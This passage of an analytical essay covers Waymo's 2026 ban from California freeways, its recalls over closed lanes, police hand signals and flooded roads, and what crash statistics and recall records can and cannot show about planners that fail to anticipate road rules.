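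On November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety." ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026) reports that the department said an incident on Highway 101 had happened despite earlier restrictions and fixes. Before the cars can return, Waymo must show that they can detect and respond safely to construction zones and emergency vehicles. Waymo also paused driverless freeway rides in other states.

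Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles over closed lanes. There is no permanent fix yet, so the vehicles are staying off freeways for now. This is a crude way to build the constraint into route planning, and it makes trips longer. A second recall covered cars that didn't stay stopped when police signalled by hand. That duty begins only when an officer signals, so no map can include it.

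A flood recall earlier in 2026 shows the same move from reacting to planning. On faster roads, Waymo's cars might slow down for a flooded lane but fail to stop, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). As a temporary remedy, Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps. Sierra Daily News reports that California now lets local emergency officials send robotaxi companies temporary "do not enter" zones. A planner can route around such a zone without having to recognise it on the road, but cars already inside still have to find a way out.

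It is unclear whether the freeway incidents were anticipation failures, because no public account establishes what information the planner had about each closure or when the car identified it. Before entering the closure, each car could have safely stayed in an open lane or taken another road, but the records don't show how late it could still have done so.

### Fewer crashes and repeated incursions

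Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* cites the company's own comparison, in which its cars have 82% fewer injury crashes and 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. California's order is consistent with these figures because it concerns one hazard on freeways, while the comparison covers all of Waymo's driverless miles, including many on city streets. Waymo says that nobody was hurt in the incidents and that the cars hit nothing, so the incidents don't add to its crash count.

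Eleven incidents without a collision are also weak evidence that entering a closed lane is safe. Even if each incident had a 24% chance of a collision, all 11 would pass without one about one time in 20. The true risk may be far lower, but a crash count can't show this until there have been many more incidents or a collision.

The incidents after the June software update don't prove that it had no effect, because Waymo might have driven many more freeway miles or passed more construction sites in the autumn. The number of incidents per closure encountered would be a better measure, but the recall reports don't include it.

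### What field records leave out

None of these cases has a comparison group. To measure how much worse a planner does when it fails to anticipate a rule, an operator would have to run the same planner with and without a model of the rule, on similar routes. Auto GCAS was installed gradually, so the Air Force could, as a partial substitute, compare crashes per flight hour in F-16s with and without it. That comparison would measure the value of the rule rather than the value of anticipating it, and differences in missions or training could distort the result.

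The cases that become public are also a skewed sample. Investigators study a rule closely after somebody dies, and manufacturers have every reason to publicise a save, but an unnecessary intervention that wastes a few minutes usually leaves no public record. The earlier experiments suggest that such losses may be the most common result of poor anticipation, so their absence from these records is little evidence that they are rare.

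Companies also choose much of what they disclose. The law requires Waymo to report a safety defect, but Waymo wrote the description of its cause, and a phrase such as "and/or" leaves the most important question unanswered. The NTSB could be more precise because Uber supplied detailed data, including the car's planned and executed actions.

Operators could collect the missing evidence without waiting for a crash. Each time a rule fires, they could record what the planner predicted, what the system did instead, and which safe actions were left. They would also need to record similar trips on which the rule didn't fire. Otherwise, they couldn't distinguish a planner that fails to anticipate the rule from one that has correctly accepted an occasional override.
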